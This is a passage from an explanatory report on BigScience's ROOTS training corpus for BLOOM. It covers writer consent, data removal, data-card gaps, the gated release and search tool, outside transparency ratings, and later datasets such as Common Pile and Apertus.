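BigScience describes its work on ROOTS as participatory, and speakers of many of the languages did choose sources and set filters. Their participation does not replace the consent of the people who wrote the texts. A Yoruba speaker who adds a news site to the catalogue can judge whether its language is natural and typical, but cannot consent to model training on behalf of the site's journalists or the people in its stories.

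In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues had already warned in general terms against "participation-washing" and against involving communities in ways that exploit them. Akiki and colleagues describe a related danger, "helicopter research", in which institutions from elsewhere direct and own the work on a community's language. To avoid it, BigScience contacted outside organisations while its goals were still open, sought diversity among the chairs of its working groups, and supported research that did not feed into BLOOM. Even so, more participants came from the United States than from any other country.

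Laurençon and colleagues give four reasons for involving language communities, none of which is about consent from writers. Speakers catch errors that outsiders miss, the results are more likely to be useful to the communities, many people can share the work of documentation, and involvement can build trust and "collective ownership". The first three are convincing, and the Yoruba speaker is a good example of why. The claim about ownership is weaker, because the organisation through which communities would have shared control never fully formed.

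### Following one request for removal

Suppose Amina Diallo, the invented person whose contact details appeared in the previous section, finds that ROOTS also contains a personal essay she posted on a website. She wants it removed.

Under the framework, she would contact the host that held the essay, ideally one in her own region. The host would check her request against guidelines suited to local law, then delete the essay from its dataset. Modelers would no longer get it when they next fetched the data. The procedure for making the request is less clear, since BigScience's early web page listed it as an open question.

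A writer whose essay is in ROOTS can at least find out that it is there, because the search tool that Piktus and colleagues built covers the whole corpus. If she searches for a sentence from the essay in quotation marks, with the original capital letters and punctuation, the tool shows a short passage around each match and an identifier for the document. She can then flag the result and explain her objection.

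However, nobody had promised to act on the flags. Piktus and colleagues write that the flags were mainly a basis for future research, and that the project's governance structure operated only while the workshop lasted. Later projects with the same hosts and agreements could use the flags to honour removal requests.

If someone did act, they could use the identifier to find the right document. But deleting the document would not affect copies that researchers had already downloaded, or the original page in Common Crawl's archive, from which anyone could extract the essay again. The stored dataset might also contain her phone number. The team redacted such details from OSCAR before training BLOOM, but Piktus and colleagues note that the stored version still has the unredacted text.

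Removing the essay from BLOOM would be harder still. Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly for each batch of text, so there is no separate record of the essay to delete. The surest way to remove its influence is to train the model again without it, and the original run used 384 graphics processors for about three and a half months. Researchers are developing "unlearning" methods that alter a trained model to behave as if it had never seen a text, but proving that nothing remains is difficult. BigScience has also published BLOOM's parameters, so a corrected version would not change the copies that other people already have.

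BLOOM probably cannot reproduce the essay if it appears in ROOTS only once. Piktus and colleagues found that the model correctly completed Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, which has at least 47 sources in ROOTS, but failed to complete a passage from *Macbeth* that has at least seven sources. Two quotations are weak evidence, though. Diallo may also object to any use of her essay, even if the model cannot reproduce it.

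### Two later approaches

Two projects in 2025 dealt with permission by applying a general rule to the data before training. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents eight terabytes of text, about five times as much as ROOTS, that is in the public domain or under a licence allowing anyone to use, change and share it. Several people who had worked on BLOOM took part. The team's two seven-billion-parameter models, trained on this text, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. At that scale, at least, a developer can get good results using only text of this kind.

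The main drawback of the Common Pile's rule is limited coverage. Most of the Common Pile is in English, and the rule excludes most newspapers, modern books and web pages. Applied to ROOTS, it would have removed most of OSCAR. The smallest languages might have lost little, since the only source for Chi Tumbuka was Wikipedia, which has an open licence. But the rule also excludes text from the communities Jernite and colleagues had in mind, which are willing to share it under conditions.

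An open licence is not quite the same as consent to training. Many writers chose their licence before large language models existed, and people sometimes attach open licences to work they do not own. The licence also does not protect people described in the text.

The training data for Apertus, a pair of models that Swiss public institutions released in September 2025, excludes text from websites that opted out. Sites can opt out by naming the crawlers they want to block in a file called robots.txt. Many sites blocked AI crawlers only after Common Crawl had archived their pages, so the Apertus team also removed a site's pages from older crawls if the site was blocking AI crawlers in early 2025.

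This rule keeps much more text, and Apertus's training data covers over 1,000 languages. The loss in performance may be small. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models of 1.5 billion parameters trained with and without the sites that had opted out. It found almost no difference in general knowledge, but excluding major publishers worsened results in specialised fields such as biomedicine.

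The disadvantage is that the rule treats silence as permission. It also gives the choice to the website's owner, so Diallo could not use it to withdraw an essay from someone else's site. An opt-out after training comes too late to affect the model. For personal data, the Apertus team planned a filter to block details from the model's output when people had asked for them to be removed. Users would download the filter every six months. It would not change the model itself and would work only for users who installed it.

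Retroactive opt-outs would have made little difference to ROOTS in 2022, because few websites had blocked AI crawlers by then.

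## The documentation, access to the corpus, and how both were received

Writers who were not asked for permission can object only if they can find out what ROOTS contains, and researchers who study BLOOM need the same information. BigScience gave outsiders descriptions of the corpus, part of its text, and a tool for searching the rest.

### The layers of documentation

The main document is the ROOTS paper, which Laurençon and colleagues presented in 2022 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Several online resources go with it:

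- a deck of data cards, each describing one component
- a map of the corpus that shows how much text each language and language family has
- a display of document sizes
- a display of filter values, which compares the catalogue text, the pseudo-crawl and OSCAR on measurements such as word repetition
- the code that the team used to collect, clean and inspect the text

Document sizes matter because a model can learn to connect distant parts of a text only if it is trained on long texts. The median document in ROOTS has 1,129 bytes, or somewhat under 200 English words, and cleaning could only make documents shorter.

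Laurençon and colleagues also checked the program code. About 5% of it is configuration files and 8% is test files, both of which they consider less useful for training. In a sample of 500,000 files, only 1% of the Python and 2% of the PHP had syntax errors.

To compare the components, the team measured how many tokens per byte BLOOM's tokenizer produced for each. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens and stores strings that are common in its training corpus as single tokens, so text that resembles that corpus needs fewer tokens per byte than unusual text. A component with a very high count may contain the wrong language or debris from crawling. Most of the outliers were legitimate, such as Wiktionary entries full of foreign words and travel guides with tables, and the team kept them as part of the variety of real writing.

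### One data card, field by field

The card for the Indonesian News Corpus is one of the more complete ones. The entries below come from a copy of the cards on Hugging Face, last updated in December 2022.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset identifier | indonesian_news_corpus |
| Description | News crawled in 2015 from six named Indonesian sites, including Kompas and Tempo |
| Homepage | A page on Mendeley Data, a repository for research data |
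| Licensing | Open licence, Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 |
| Speaker locations | South-eastern Asia, Indonesia |
| Sizes | 0.0172% of the total, 6.5603% of the Indonesian text |
| Filters applied | Four functions, which remove duplicate documents, repeated template text, empty documents and documents under 300 bytes |

A reader can learn from this that the text is journalism from one country and one year, so it has nothing on later events and little informal language. The homepage leads to the original dataset, and a programmer could repeat the cleaning with the function names and the published code.

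The card is less helpful about rights. It gives the dataset's licence but does not record whether the six news companies agreed to it. The catalogue form included questions about custodians and personal information, but the card has no field for either. The card also omits the number of articles, each site's share, and how much text the filters removed.

The card's two percentages also seem to give different sizes for the same dataset. If the total is the whole 1,614 gigabytes, 0.0172% is about 278 megabytes, but 6.5603% of the 20 gigabytes of Indonesian is about 1.3 gigabytes, nearly five times as much. Other Indonesian cards have the same discrepancy. The percentages may leave out OSCAR, which would shrink the Indonesian total proportionally far more than the overall total, but the card doesn't explain them.

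### Blank and contradictory cards

Other cards have much less information. BigScience's *roots_en_uncorpus* card, for a collection of United Nations documents, lists only the sizes and filters. Its description, homepage, licensing and speaker locations are blank. The card for Wikisource, a library of free texts, has the same four gaps, although Wikisource supplies about 70% of the Assamese text in ROOTS. The card for BigScience's *roots fr wiktionary* is empty.

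Some of the completed fields contradict each other. The card for one Indonesian component, indo4b_jw300, gives the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, in its text, but a non-commercial Creative Commons licence in its tag. Its description covers all of Indo4B, a compilation of 12 corpora, without explaining that this component is only JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witness texts. The list of filters includes an unexplained step named "KILL".

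The most informative description among the Indonesian cards belongs to a tiny component, a set of stories that people told from a series of pictures of a frog. It records where and when researchers collected the stories, and the speakers' education and social class. This is the kind of detail that BigScience had hoped to gather about language users, but the component makes up 0.0047% of the Indonesian text. Its filter list is a note with one word per line, as if each word were a filter: "no processing at all as unnecessary dedup was caught late". ("Dedup" is short for the removal of duplicates.)

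These cards show that a component can have a card but little documentation, though they are too few to show how common such faults are across all 498 components.

### The gated release

Le Scao and colleagues report that BigScience could distribute 223 of the 498 components, about 45%. They considered each component's licence, its privacy risks and any agreement with its original custodian. They do not say how many of the other 275 were withheld for each reason, or what share of the text the 223 contain. That share could be far from 45%, because some components are thousands of times larger than others.

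To download a component, a user must log in to Hugging Face, share their contact details, and tick a box agreeing to follow the BigScience Ethical Charter. Until then, the user can list the files but not open them, according to the notice on one of BigScience's repositories.

The gate lets BigScience see who has asked for the data and makes users aware of BigScience's values, but it cannot control what they do with their copies. It is looser than the original plan, under which individuals could not download data at all.

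Researchers who needed the other components could apply through an online form, describing a relevant project. Piktus and colleagues write that successful applicants joined the BigScience Data organisation on Hugging Face, whose members had access to the full corpus. Full access helped researchers studying BLOOM, since an analysis of less than half of the components could miss the source of a model's behaviour. But outside critics needed the project's approval to get it.

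### How the ROOTS Search Tool works

The search tool reduced that dependence. Anyone could use it to search the whole corpus, including components they could not download, but it returned only short passages. Piktus and colleagues built it with two kinds of search.

Fuzzy search, the default, finds passages that share words with the query:

1. The team cut the corpus's 598 million documents into 2.17 billion snippets of at most 128 words. The longest document had 282,571 words.
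2. It built 13 indexes, one for each large language or group of languages and one for program code. They take up about 2.5 terabytes, more than the text itself.
3. For each query, the tool ranks snippets with BM25, a standard formula that rewards matching words, gives rare words more weight and corrects for length.

Exact search looks for one string of characters in every language at once. It uses a suffix array, the same kind of index the team had used to find duplicates in OSCAR. The tool shows the total number of matches and lists them in random order.

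Fuzzy search probably works less well in many of the smaller languages. For English, French and Arabic, the team used software designed for each language, which can recognise related forms of a word. For Catalan, it used the Spanish version. For Vietnamese, Basque and the South Asian and African languages, the software only split the text at spaces. Swahili verbs take many prefixes, so a search for one form would miss most of the others.

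The tool hides personal information in its results with an improved version of the patterns that BigScience used on OSCAR. It marks each replacement in colour, so a user who searches for "gmail.com" can see that a passage contains an email address without seeing the address. People can also search for their own phone number to check whether it is in the corpus. However, the patterns don't hide names, and Piktus and colleagues acknowledge that the tool could help someone collect information about a person.

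### What searches revealed

Piktus and colleagues used the tool to compare BLOOM's output with its training data. Earlier researchers had reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 continued the phrase "Two Muslims walked into" with violence 66% of the time. BLOOM mentioned guns or death in four of ten attempts, but ten attempts are too few for a reliable comparison. Searching the training data was more informative. Many OSCAR passages containing "Two Muslims" mentioned violence or terrorism, while those from scientific papers, Wikipedia and the pseudo-crawled sites were more varied. This is some evidence that choosing sources by hand affected how the corpus depicts Muslims, though the paper gives no counts.

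A search can also show whether BLOOM could have learned a fact. ROOTS has 231 references to the death of Queen Elizabeth, but they are about Elizabeth I, who died in 1603, so the model could not have learned of Elizabeth II's death in September 2022. When the team asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been moved across Egypt for the second time, BLOOM generated the answer that the first time was in the late 19th century, from San Francisco to Cairo. The team found no mention in the corpus of anything making that journey, so the model had not copied the claim from a source.

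Other searches exposed faults in the corpus and its documentation:

- At least five OSCAR snippets wrongly argued that Barack Obama was born in Kenya.
- An OSCAR news article had lost its opening paragraphs.
- ROOTS contains Danish and Ukrainian, which are not among its 46 listed languages.
- A researcher found material from XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another, and concluded that nobody should use XNLI to evaluate BLOOM.

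The last two affect how people interpret BLOOM's results. If a test was in the training data, a model may score well by reproducing memorized answers. Researchers who test BLOOM on an "unseen" language should first check that the language is absent from the training data.

The tool is better for finding examples than for measuring the corpus. Piktus and colleagues had not yet added word frequencies or a way for other programs to run searches. They could link to original web pages only for the pseudo-crawl, because source information was inconsistent in the rest of the corpus. This fell short of the corpus makers' aim of keeping every document traceable.

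### Outside ratings

Three sets of ratings compared BLOOM, or its variant BLOOMZ, with other models. In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023), Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University chose 12 requirements from the European Parliament's draft of the law and used public information to score ten providers on each, out of four points. BLOOM came first with 36 of 48 points. It did well on data sources and data governance but lost a point for its summary of copyrighted training data, a requirement on which most providers scored zero.

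The same group's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) rated models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. BLOOMZ scored 53, one point behind Meta's Llama 2. It met six of the ten indicators on data, more than any other model. The ten included the size and sources of the data, its creators, its copyright status and the personal information in it. BLOOMZ is BLOOM with further training on example tasks from 83 datasets, so its scores do not measure ROOTS alone.

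In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse rated models as open, partly open or closed on 14 points, including training data, code and documentation. BLOOMZ was among the most open text generators, though it received only partial credit for its licence, which prohibits certain uses. Their work led to the European Open Source AI Index.

These ratings are good evidence that ROOTS was unusually well documented for its time. They are weaker evidence that the documentation was accurate or complete, because they covered the corpus as a whole and could not reveal blank fields in individual cards. The Stanford ratings were also not fully independent. Rishi Bommasani had contributed to BigScience's data work, and Shayne Longpre co-wrote both the transparency index and the ROOTS paper. The criteria for both ratings are public, though, so readers can check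 the judgements.

### Comparison with the EU template

In July 2025 the European Commission published a template for the summary of training content that the AI Act requires from providers of general-purpose models. The template is meant to help people, including copyright holders, exercise their rights without forcing companies to disclose every document.

| The template asks for | What BigScience published for ROOTS |
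|---|---|
| Types of data, broad size range and languages | Size of each language in bytes |
| Names of the large public datasets | Names of all 498 components |
| The top 10% of scraped domains by volume, with a lower requirement for small companies | Separate components for the pseudo-crawled sites, but no web addresses in the OSCAR text |
| Measures to respect copyright opt-outs | An account of seeking permission from some providers |
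| Measures to remove illegal content | Filters for pornographic spam, with their code |

ROOTS is documented in much more detail than the template requires on most points, and the template does not require providers to release or index any text. But a website owner might learn more from a completed template about whether a crawler took their pages. To check the OSCAR text, which makes up 38% of the corpus, the owner would have to search for sentences from the site or go back to the original OSCAR release.

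### What still works

The search tool has stopped working. Its Hugging Face page, BigScience's *roots-search*, showed a runtime error in what appears to be a 2026 copy. Another copy, of uncertain date, has the status "Paused" and a user's question, "Is this tool down for good?", listed with no replies. The code is public, but running it would require access to the full corpus and storage for its very large indexes.

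The cards and datasets are easier to preserve because they are stored files, while the search tool needs servers that someone pays for and maintains. Without the tool, outsiders can check the 275 withheld components only by applying for access, and writers have no simple way to find their own text.

In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced on 3 September that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts all of this, for about $12.9 billion. He promised that Hugging Face would remain an open platform and that users would not need Nvidia hardware. The announcement does not mention ROOTS or BigScience.

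The US Justice Department has been asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key route for distributing AI, according to a Reuters report described in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). On 4 December 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the companies still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approved.
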